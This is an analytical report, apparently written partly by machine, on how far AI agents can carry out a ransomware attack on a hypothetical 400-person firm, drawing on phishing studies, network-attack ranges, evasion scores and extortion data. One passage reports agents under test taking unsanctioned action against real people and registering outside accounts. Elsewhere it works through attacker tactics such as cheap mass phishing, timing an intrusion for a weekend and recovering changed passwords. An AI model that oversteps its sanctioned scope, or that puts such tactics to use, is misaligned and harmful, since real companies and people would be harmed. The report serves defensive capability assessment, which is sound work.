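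An AI-written email cost about 3 cents, and each click cost about 30 cents. The researcher's emails were more than twice as effective, but each click took about half an hour of skilled work. An attacker who wants many clicks would do better with the AI-written emails, even though they are less persuasive.

### From a click to access

Suppose Harrow's employees behave like the university's and decide independently. Emailing 44 of them would cost $1.32 and give the criminals a 99% chance of at least one click. If they needed one particular administrator to click, the chance would be 10%. Sending her ten more emails wouldn't help as much as ten more runs help an agent in a test, because she remembers the earlier emails and may report them.

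After clicking, the person still has to type in a password, open a file or approve a request, and neither study's click rate measures how often people do so. If one in ten of those who clicked also gave away a working password, the criminals would have to email about 100 people for each password, at a cost of $3. That is still very cheap, but any of those recipients might alert the contractor.

Ratings of persuasiveness are even weaker evidence that phishing would get an attacker into a network. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails realistic and not very suspicious, but their ratings don't show whether they would have acted on the emails at work.

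### Voice calls

Voice phishing used to need a person on every call. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults for *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call. Across five scams, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for a call in the cloned voice of a sister in distress.

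These percentages include people who were unsure, and nobody in the survey had to hand over money or a password, so they are probably more useful for comparing scams than for predicting how many employees would give an intruder access. Calls impersonating MasterCard or Gmail support did much worse than emotional appeals, and a call from a fake IT department might get results closer to those of the support calls.

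Sounding human mattered less than being persuasive. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the same study, reports that listeners recognized real human voices as human less than half the time, so many were suspicious of every caller. It also estimates that human callers on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice systems would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, the fastest to recover its development cost would need 226 days of continuous calling. An attacker seeking a ransom from Harrow has far more to gain from a successful call than the scammers in this estimate.

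Deception using AI has also worked in live conversations. In a controlled experiment with 240 participants, reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and Carvalho, 2024), an automated caller persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about such calls. JPMorganChase warns in *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) that callers with cloned voices are now persuading employees to grant access to internal systems.

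### Sign-in methods that resist phishing

Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, for all critical services. The kind of second factor matters, because an employee fooled by a caller can read out a code from a text message as easily as a password, or type both into a fake page.

Passkeys and hardware security keys remove that possibility. The employee's device holds a secret that the employee never sees, and it signs in only to the website where the employee set it up. On a fake page, the employee has nothing to type and the device doesn't respond. A more persuasive email may still get more clicks, but those clicks no longer give the attacker a usable password or code.

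This protects only the sign-in. An employee can still open a malicious file, and a flaw in Harrow's remote-access server may let an attacker in without signing in. Companies also need a way to replace lost keys. If Harrow's help desk will register a new key for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone, the criminals can deceive the help desk instead.

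## Moving through a network once inside

The criminals have a foothold on the server that Harrow Pumps' staff use to work from home. They still have to reach the product designs and the backups, which are on other machines, and they usually need to gain higher privileges on the way. The strongest AI agents now do this reliably in small test networks with no defenders, typically for a few hundred dollars. Weaker agents tend to take over a few machines and then get stuck, and it is often unclear whether more time would have helped.

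### Why planning matters more here than any one skill

An intruder inside a network mostly repeats actions used elsewhere in an attack, such as exploiting a known flaw or signing in with a password. These actions are harder here because they depend on each other. At Harrow, the first server might hold the password of a maintenance account that works on only one internal machine, and that machine might hold the records that identify the backup server. An agent that overlooks the password may never reach the backups, and even an agent that finds it may have to remember it through hundreds of later actions and think to try it on the right machine.

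Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark built to test this kind of work. It lists decisions that lateral movement requires, such as working out which passwords open which machines and deciding when to move on instead of digging deeper into a machine the agent already controls. The typical failures it lists are losing track of earlier findings, choosing the wrong branch, following a plan into a dead end, and acting on an outdated picture of the network. According to Irregular, models that do well on separate tasks commonly fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix their own errors.

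Agents are much more likely to finish a long attack if they can recover from their mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each one. If any mistake ends the attack, the agent finishes 19% of its runs. If it can repair half of its mistakes, it finishes 44%, and if it can repair nine out of ten, it finishes 85%. The error rate is 5% in all three cases, so a test of separate skills that scored only first attempts would show no improvement.

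Irregular's results for two OpenAI models fit this picture. On isolated network-attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% of the time. CyScenarioBench tests whole scenarios, in which Irregular takes attackers' choices from real incidents and rebuilds them in new networks. On these, the models' average success rates were 59% and 27%. Planning probably doesn't explain the entire drop, because some scenarios also include simulated employees to deceive and monitoring tools that react to the intruder.

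GPT-6 Astra seems to fail these scenarios mostly because it is unreliable. It solved nine of the ten at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the tenth counted as zero in the average, the model's success rate on the other nine was about 66%, so an attacker who could retry would soon complete any of them. The tenth could be beyond the model's ability, but its failures there are weak evidence of that without a published number of attempts.

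### The Last Ones

The longest public record of agents inside a network comes from AISI's cyber range The Last Ones. It has roughly 20 machines across four subnets, which are sections of a network that administrators can isolate from one another. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and counts how many of the 32 steps it completes.

Before April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model, averaging 16 steps. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten runs. Each finished run counts as 32 steps, so the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18, more than half of the total.

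The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, and AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. These samples are too small to rank the two models. If two equally good models finished nine of twenty runs between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. AISI also thinks recent models would probably have done better with more than 100 million tokens, so both results probably understate what the models can do.

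Models that anyone can download did worse. GLM-5.2, the best of them when AISI ran its comparison, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time.

Starting a fresh agent at step 11, with an accurate summary of everything discovered so far, could show whether GLM-5.2 lacked security skill or lost track of its plan. The second explanation would be more likely if the fresh agent got through, while failure in the same place would suggest that the step itself was too hard. AISI reports no such experiment. The answer matters especially for cheap models. At AISI's prices, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus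 4.6, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step.

### How quickly agents have learned to do longer tasks

A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so no agent could finish it until agents could work on a single goal for a long time. AISI measures this ability separately by estimating the longest task, in human expert time, that each model can complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

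In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering.

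The trend doesn't depend much on any one model. Leaving out any single model released before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When a model solves nearly every task, the tasks can't measure how much more it could do. Most of the expert times are also estimates, because AISI timed experts on only somewhat more than a third of its tasks.

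These tasks are also self-contained puzzles. A task that would take an expert twelve hours can involve a single program, so the agent never has to keep track of a changing network, which Irregular considers much of what makes lateral movement difficult. AISI left its ranges out of the estimate because it had only two at the time. The trend is therefore indirect evidence about lateral movement. It suggests that the length of an intrusion is unlikely to hold agents back for long, but they might still fail for reasons the trend doesn't measure.

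### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones and arranged them into a path, so a model could in principle succeed by recognizing familiar mistakes one after another. AISI left such a path out of Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Thesis9 reports that the simulated network follows many standard defensive practices. According to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Designing, building and securing it took five months.

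The two newer OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate on this network at 78% or higher, by the same method that gives an upper bound after a string of failures. Because all 12 runs were against one network, they don't show how many other companies' networks the model could get through.

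According to Constantin, AISI said that the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. An agent needs to work this way when it starts without a set plan and its first ideas fail. This behavior also makes it less likely that the models were recalling solutions to similar exercises.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. For example, AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users.

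Because of the configuration mistake, the agents also began in what AISI describes as a position of assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold in the network but no login details. Lateral movement always begins with a foothold, so this does little to weaken the result as a test of it. But the extra access may have let the agents reach machines that one compromised server could not normally reach, which would have saved them part of the work.

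AISI considers the results evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the models, because one criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. However, "end-to-end" overstates what the agents did, given where they started.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team responding to the agents. The network was smaller than most companies' and contained no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network has less to navigate but also offers an intruder fewer openings. The agents also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

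For these reasons, the result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could do the same to Harrow. It also doesn't show the most the model could do, which is why AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9 also corrects some press reports that the model did in five hours what had taken people five months. People spent those five months building the network, and nobody has published how long a human team would need to break through it.

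GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the table suggests. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the failures show only that it is considerably worse at this range than the two Astra models. It may be unable to succeed at any budget, or it may just need a much larger one.

### A thousand small networks and a one-hour limit

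AISI has few ranges because experts build them by hand. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced 1,148 small networks from known vulnerabilities in 113 products. Each network has three layers, each with one vulnerable machine, and an agent has to take over the machine in one layer before it can reach the next. The first machine is exposed to the outside, so the test includes initial access as well as two moves deeper into the network.

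The agents did much worse here than on Zero Energy. The percentages below come from one attempt at each network, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Failed after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

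The last column is the share of runs with a foothold that got no further than the first or second machine. Jiang and colleagues rightly conclude that there is a substantial gap between getting a foothold and completing an attack, but for all four models, more runs failed at the first machine than at the other two combined. For example, 26% of Kimi K3's runs failed at the first machine and 18% at the next two combined. A run that gets past the first machine is probably on a network that suits the model, so the later machines may look easier than they are. Even so, these results don't suggest that moving through a network is harder for agents than getting into it.

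The results differ from AISI's partly because Jiang and colleagues did not test any of the strongest models. Their one-hour time limit probably explains a good deal of the difference as well. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so it would have scored zero there under that limit. In Jiang and colleagues' largest networks, of about 50 machines, at least half of GLM-5.2's runs lasted the full 60 minutes, and some of those would surely have succeeded with more time. GPT-5.6 Luna's median run across all the networks lasted only 27 minutes, so most of its failures came from stopping early, refusing the task or giving up, and a higher limit alone would have changed little.

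At least up to about 50 machines, a larger network seems mainly to slow the attack. Going from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered each model's success rate by roughly ten percentage points and increased the time taken by 71% to 84%. Some runs were already hitting the time limit, which may explain part of the drop in success. Harrow, with its four hundred employees, would have several times as many machines, and nobody has measured whether the pattern continues that far.

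### What the agents didn't know

Those success rates also depended on the agents knowing which programs to attack, which public flaw each one had, and any passwords they needed. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with less information, the rates fell sharply.

| What Kimi K3 knew | Took the first machine | Took all three | Finished after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and goal | 46% | 15% | 33% |
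| The same, plus a map of the network | 53% | 20% | 38% |
| The same, plus the flaws and passwords | 74% | 56% | 76% |

These figures come from a slightly different set of runs, collected as training data, but they agree closely with the study's main results. The first row is closest to the situation of the criminals at Harrow. With only an address and a goal, Kimi K3 finished a third of the attacks in which it had gained a foothold, and with full information it finished three quarters. A map of the network helped only a little. Knowing where the flaws were helped most, or possibly knowing what they were called, since the model may have read about these public flaws in training.

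In AgentCyberRange, agents that attacked web applications from outside had the same weakness. Inside a network, the problem comes up again at every machine, and each wrong guess uses up time.

When building their networks, Jiang and colleagues kept only those in which DeepSeek V4-Pro could complete the whole attack with working instructions for every exploit. When the same model was told what the flaws were but not how to exploit them, it completed 36% of the attacks. It could evidently carry out every action required and keep going to the end, but it usually couldn't work out the exploits by itself in the time available. A criminal with some skill could provide them, or a stronger model could work them out once and leave the cheaper one to carry on.

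The benchmark excludes any network that DeepSeek V4-Pro could not finish even with instructions, so it may make that model look slightly more capable than it is. At least some of the excluded attacks are possible, because when Jiang and colleagues gave 150 of the excluded networks to Kimi K3 with the same instructions, it finished 12.

### Which models still hit a wall

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have shown no capability limit in small corporate networks without active defenders. They solved every completed run of a range with stronger controls than any AISI had used before, at a cost that was trivial compared with a ransom. The only possible exception is the one CyScenarioBench scenario that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve, and it may involve something other than lateral movement. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished both of AISI's earlier ranges, though not every time. AISI has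 not yet published Zero Energy results for it or for any other company's models. These ranges don't include much larger networks or cloud systems, so they don't show whether agents would fail there.

The best evidence that agents get stuck at some steps regardless of spending is still the flat curve that McFadyen and colleagues found for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 looks similar, but that result comes from ten runs with one set of tools, and AISI says it made no special effort to get the most out of the downloadable models. Prompting GLM-5.2 to continue might help, as it did for two other downloadable models in Kang and colleagues' exploit tests.

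Even if more spending can't get GLM-5.2 past the point where it stalled, that limit applies to that particular chain of 32 steps. The same model took over all three machines in 41% of Jiang and colleagues' networks when it was given the flaws, and in 11% when it had only the entry address and the goal. A criminal group using it against Harrow could therefore expect to get past the first server some of the time, provided the network happened to be arranged in its favor or a person could step in when the agent got stuck.

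Attackers who rely on downloadable models may already have a better one than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed 15 percentage points more of the networks than GLM-5.2 did with the same information. In its mid-2026 comparison, AISI said it would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights, which the company had announced for the end of July. Testing it on The Last Ones would show whether the best downloadable model still gets stuck at step 11.

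## Staying undetected while defenders respond

Nobody was watching the networks in the previous section. But Harrow Pumps pays a contractor to read its alerts, so the criminals have to avoid triggering an alert or finish before the contractor acts on it. On the clearest public measure, the best AI agents evade security tools about half the time, and newer models have done no better than older ones. Few published tests have pitted an agent against an active defender, and the main ones used an attacking model that is now much weaker than the best.

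### Why detection is different

When an exploit fails, the agent usually finds out at once and can try something else. But if it sets off an alert, only the contractor sees it, and the agent may carry on for hours while the contractor works out which machines to disconnect. Staying hidden therefore usually doesn't meet Heelan's second condition for a task that depends only on tokens, which is that the agent can check its own answers quickly and accurately.

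Rehearsal helps the criminals only partly. They can buy the security software Harrow uses, but they can't copy Harrow's settings, its normal network traffic or the contractor's judgment, and they may get only one try on the live network.

### Irregular's evasion scores

One of the three domains in Irregular's suite of isolated challenges is avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The table shows average success rates for five OpenAI models. The figures for the oldest two come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex and its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol has two rows because Irregular published two sets of results for it.

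| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because Irregular published them together. GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges against real products as GPT-5.6 Sol and about twice the share of multi-stage scenarios, but scored only one point higher on evasion. Its other improvements seem to have done almost nothing for evasion. Sol's evasion score differed by five points between the two reports, so small differences in that column mean little, and the apparent rise from 49% to 56% may not be real.

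A score of 52% is far from a complete inability to evade detection. Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 challenges in the suite at least once, so both could do every evasion task some of the time. GPT-6 Astra solved 20, and the two it missed must have been evasion tasks because it never failed in the other two domains. If the suite hadn't changed, the newest model failed two tasks that weaker ones had solved, which suggests that these models solve those tasks only occasionally.

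Irregular doesn't say how many of the 22 tasks test evasion. If there were seven, GPT-6 Astra must have averaged 73% on the five it could solve to average 52% overall. The model could therefore get past some security tools fairly reliably and others hardly ever, and Harrow's safety would depend on which tools it had installed.

Irregular hasn't published evasion scores at different budgets, so it is unclear whether longer runs would help. Repeating a task would certainly help, but at Harrow the first failed attempt may trigger the alert that the contractor reads.

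Irregular has also repeatedly judged that its results overstate what models could do in a real operation. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes this to the model getting worse when it had to make decisions quickly, a weakness that matters most where avoiding detection is critical. GPT-5.5 solved every isolated challenge, but *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still lists operational security, an attacker's care not to reveal the operation, among the model's limitations.

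### What the large ranges leave out

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. Defensive tools could have blocked some of the agents' actions, and defenders could have cut off the agents' access. A penalty would at least have lowered the scores of agents that took many such actions. Without any of these, an agent that tries thousands of passwords can score as well as one that needs a single attempt. In July, AISI said its ranges still had the same gaps.

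OpenAI's range was similar. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the range had no defenses or monitoring that could disrupt a model once discovered, and its networks had less clutter than real ones, which made the best route easier to find. OpenAI used how consistently a model succeeded as an indirect sign of whether it could avoid discovery, reasoning that some detection systems look for large numbers of attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited flaws in web applications in 90% of its attempts in a test with no detection, and scored 53% on Irregular's evasion tasks.

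AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response and endpoint detection, software that watches individual machines for suspicious behavior. In May, it again said it was adding active defenses. AISI's posts published by late October include no results from such a range. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December, had nobody responding to the intruder.

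Two episodes on AISI's own systems show that whether agents are detected depends heavily on the monitoring. In July, AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform that had the same defenses as the original. One basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This is stronger evidence that the alerting system was weak than that the agents were stealthy, but many companies probably rely on something similar.

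In the other episode, agents under test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI discovered the activity when its monitoring flagged an unusual outgoing connection, and then shut down the running tests. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with outside services. AISI could stop the agents completely because they were running on its own machines, whereas Harrow could only cut off the criminals' access, leaving them free to try again.

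### Tests with an active defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, provides the most direct comparison of attacks with and without a defender. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked several test networks, first with nobody defending and then against an AI defender. The table gives the results with Opus 4.6 on both sides. In the two smaller tests, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, hidden markers that prove it reached a machine.

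| Network | No defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | 11 machines in 4 hours | 6 machines in 12 hours |
| Military exercise | 16 machines in 48 hours, over several sessions | None in 7 hours |

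The zeros are weak evidence about detection, because the defender on the 30-machine network blocked nearly all connections to every machine before the attacker had established itself, which left the servers unreachable. The test did not measure whether the network remained usable. Harrow couldn't block connections this broadly, because its staff need the remote-access server to work from home.

The military result also looks stronger than it is, because the undefended attacker had about seven times as long as the defended one. The undefended attacker took over three machines in its first session of just over four hours, so a fairer estimate of the defender's effect over a single session is a drop from about three machines to none. Even so, the defended run is the best published example of detection stopping an agent. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes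 later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get around the block and failed.

On the company network, the defender slowed the attacker but did not stop it. The defender changed the administrators' passwords but did not change the original ones on its monitoring software, and the attacker used that software to recover the new passwords. In another run, the defender was alias2-mini, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics. It detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but later locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

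Each of these comparisons rests on only one or a few runs. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more runs on the company and military networks, all with a defender. In each run, Opus 4.6 attacked while imitating one of five hacking groups linked to governments. The study counts all ten runs on the company network as wins for the attacker and all ten on the military network as successful defenses or stalemates.

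The split was probably less clean than that. In one of the ten runs counted as attacker wins, the attacker took only two machines, both at the edge of the network, which doesn't seem to meet the study's standard of three machines or control of the whole domain. In one of the ten successful defenses, the attacker also took two machines, though only after the defender's session had ended.

How quickly the defenders noticed the attacker had little to do with who won. The fastest detection on the company network came after 8 minutes, but the attacker still took over all 12 machines. In another run, the attacker took over the entire domain in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the original passwords on security tools before the attack mattered more than anything the defenders did during it. They attribute the different outcomes on the two networks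 to layout, since the military network had stronger barriers between its parts. But the military network also had better passwords, and two networks are too few to separate these explanations.

These defenders had some unrealistic advantages. They had administrator access to every machine, and they started 30 minutes before an attack they had been told to expect. Harrow has had years to prepare, but its contractor doesn't know which day the attack will come and probably sees many false alarms. Opus 4.6 is also a weak stand-in for today's attackers, since it averaged only half the steps of The Last Ones, a range that later models finished. Nobody has published a comparable test of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, so we don't know whether defenders like these would stop them.

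### A lasting limit or an untested skill

The flat evasion scores are the main evidence that difficulty staying undetected will hold agents back for some time. Opus 4.6's behavior also fits this view. Balassone and colleagues saw it use none of the usual techniques for avoiding detection in any of the 20 runs, even when it was imitating groups known for using them. Some attackers made tens of thousands of password guesses, which would go unnoticed at Harrow only if nobody was looking.

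But these attackers had little reason to be quiet. The study measured success by the machines they took, so a noisy run that took many still counted as a win. Balassone and colleagues plan to test whether instructions focused on stealth, or specialized tools, would change the results. Until someone does, the lack of stealth is only weak evidence that the models can't be stealthy. Past results are another reason for caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost to Zero Energy every time, but the next generation won every completed run.

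The lack of feedback is a better reason to expect a lasting limit than the scores are, because even a more capable model can't see the contractor's screen. It may get better at guessing what will attract attention, as skilled human intruders do, but it can't find out whether it guessed right by using more computation during the attack. Perfect stealth is therefore unlikely, though agents could still become stealthy enough to succeed often.

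### When speed can replace stealth

An attacker doesn't need to stay hidden if the attack is over before anyone responds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours. If Harrow's contractor works office hours, it won't respond to an alert raised at six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. An attack starting then at the model's usual pace would be over by Saturday morning, however many alerts it set off. GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 42.6 hours, would normally finish before Monday morning too.

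The same attack seems much less likely to succeed against a company that responds within an hour at any time of day. The defender in the military exercise contained the attack 48 minutes after it began, and no model has come close to finishing Zero Energy that quickly. Automatic responses could be faster, but alias2-mini's early detection on the company network didn't help it because it responded poorly. Attackers can therefore substitute speed for stealth only against defenders who respond slowly or badly. There may be many such defenders, but the published tests don't show how many.

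The need for stealth also depends on what the attacker wants. The criminals at Harrow plan to reveal themselves with a ransom demand, so they have to stay hidden for a few days at most. A spy who wants to read the company's email for a year can't make up for poor stealth by working faster. If the spy runs a 1% risk of discovery each day, the chance of lasting the year is less than 3%. With a 10% daily risk, the criminals would still have a 73% chance of getting through a three-day weekend.

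## Turning access into money or physical damage

Suppose the criminals reach Harrow Pumps' product designs and backups before the contractor can stop them. They control the machines they wanted, but they haven't earned anything yet. Most tests of agents end here or earlier, because control of the last machine counts as success. The remaining steps depend on the attacker's goal. Agents can steal from some programs on a blockchain without anyone's cooperation, and in laboratory tests they have pushed simulated industrial processes into harmful states. But a ransom depends on the victim's decision to pay, and more computation does little to change that decision.

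### When the exploit is the theft

A smart contract pays out money according to its code, without a person approving the payment. If a flaw makes the contract pay the wrong person, an attacker can steal money just by exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's benchmark SCONE-bench measures how much money agents can steal this way. It gives the agent a contract and a private copy of the blockchain, then counts the simulated money the agent ends up with.

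In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 exploits that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited every contract, including one that no other model could exploit, and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best Anthropic model. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and only its best attempt counted.

Measuring how much money an agent takes reveals a skill that success rates miss. In the original version of the benchmark, Anthropic found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could both exploit the same flaw. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5, which had looked for everything else the flaw affected, took $3.5 million.

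But $35 million is a poor estimate of what a thief would earn, because the benchmark includes only contracts that thieves had already robbed. A few large thefts also dominate the totals. Among the more recent contracts in the original version, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money. GPT-5's search of contracts with no known flaws, described earlier, is a better guide to profit. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, which left a profit of only $109 per flaw after the cost of the search. One would have paid nearly $19,000 at its peak in June, but only about $2,500 when the agents found it in October. A real attacker used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

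This kind of theft suits agents because it meets all three of Heelan's conditions. The agent can search by itself, its final balance shows whether the exploit worked, and it can rehearse on an exact copy of the target. Stealing from Harrow's bank account would be different because the bank may question, delay or reverse an unusual transfer, and the criminals can't rehearse against the bank's staff. They would also need an account to receive the money, which another bank could freeze. SCONE-bench provides no evidence about these obstacles, and it even excludes blockchain thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception.

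### Fewer victims pay

To collect a ransom, the criminals need Harrow's managers to decide that paying is worthwhile, and victims now pay less often. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports figures from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. In the third quarter of 2025, 23% of all victims paid, as did 19% of those whose data was stolen without any files being locked. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had dropped to 15% and the overall rate had reached a new low. Coveware's clients have professional advice, so other victims may pay more often.

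More attacks don't necessarily bring in more money, either. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 while their total revenue hardly changed. Criminals may exaggerate, so the true rise could be smaller, but the estimate is still a reason to doubt that cheaper break-ins would raise their income in proportion.

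Computation is already a small expense for a gang. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range cost $168. The median ransom payment Coveware reported for the second quarter was $150,000, so if the share of victims who pay falls from 19% to 15%, a gang loses an average of $6,000 per victim. A gang might save a lot by replacing skilled intruders with an agent, but after that, even free tokens would add little to its profits.

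Cheap access may still help gangs that depend on attacking many organizations. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira gang used one vulnerability to attack record numbers of organizations. Akira asks for less than gangs that pursue large companies, and its victims pay more often than average. Coveware told SecurityWeek that smaller organizations can't afford large ransoms but are easier to disrupt. Agents seem well suited to this strategy because it needs many similar break-ins. Harrow, with four hundred employees, is a typical target, since companies with 101 to 1,000 employees made up 35% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other size group.

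### What extortion still needs from people

Agents can already do much of the work of choosing a victim and deciding what to threaten. In intrusions at Mexican government organizations that ended in February 2026, the attacker used OpenAI's models to process stolen data and summarize it in Spanish, according to *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial-security company Dragos. The same skill could help a gang find the files Harrow would least want published. The next section covers campaigns in which AI did part of the extortion.

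Agents can probably also handle much of the negotiation, given how well they write deceptive emails and conduct scam calls. Convincing the victim that paying will help is harder. If the criminals have locked Harrow's files, they can unlock a few to prove that they have the key. If they have only stolen data, they can only promise to delete it, and no amount of computation can prove that they kept no copy.

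Victims have good reason to doubt such promises. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, another gang stole customer data from the software company Klue and reportedly received a ransom to delete it, but a second group also had samples. Coveware thinks fewer victims pay partly because more of them know about such outcomes. This distrust would hurt a new gang even if its agents kept every promise.

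Some of the most profitable extortion also relies heavily on people. Large payments from law firms to a gang called Silent Ransom helped push the average payment reported by Coveware to $1.88 million, more than twelve times the median. The gang's members phone employees posing as IT support, which an agent could also do. But in some cases they have walked into law offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer, and an agent would need a person to do that.

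The criminals then have to launder the ransom, or turn it into money they can spend without revealing who they are. Gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, and Chainalysis can trace many of the payments because the blockchain is a public record. An agent could move the money between accounts, but an exchange or a middleman usually has to accept it eventually, and could freeze, keep or report it. People who steal from smart contracts have the same problem. There seem to be no public tests of agents at laundering, so it is unclear how much they could help.

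Agents may make extortion easier by reducing the need for trusted partners. In many gangs, developers provide the ransomware and "affiliates" carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Coveware has reported that some developers cheated their affiliates, which damaged trust that police action had already weakened. A gang that uses agents for the break-in needs fewer affiliates. It also depends less on its members' health. In January 2020, one gang stopped answering Coveware for several weeks, then explained that a virus had made its whole team ill.

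### Reaching and misusing industrial equipment

An attacker who wants to damage a plant has to get from its office network to the equipment that runs it. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates such an attack in seven steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI said the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps.

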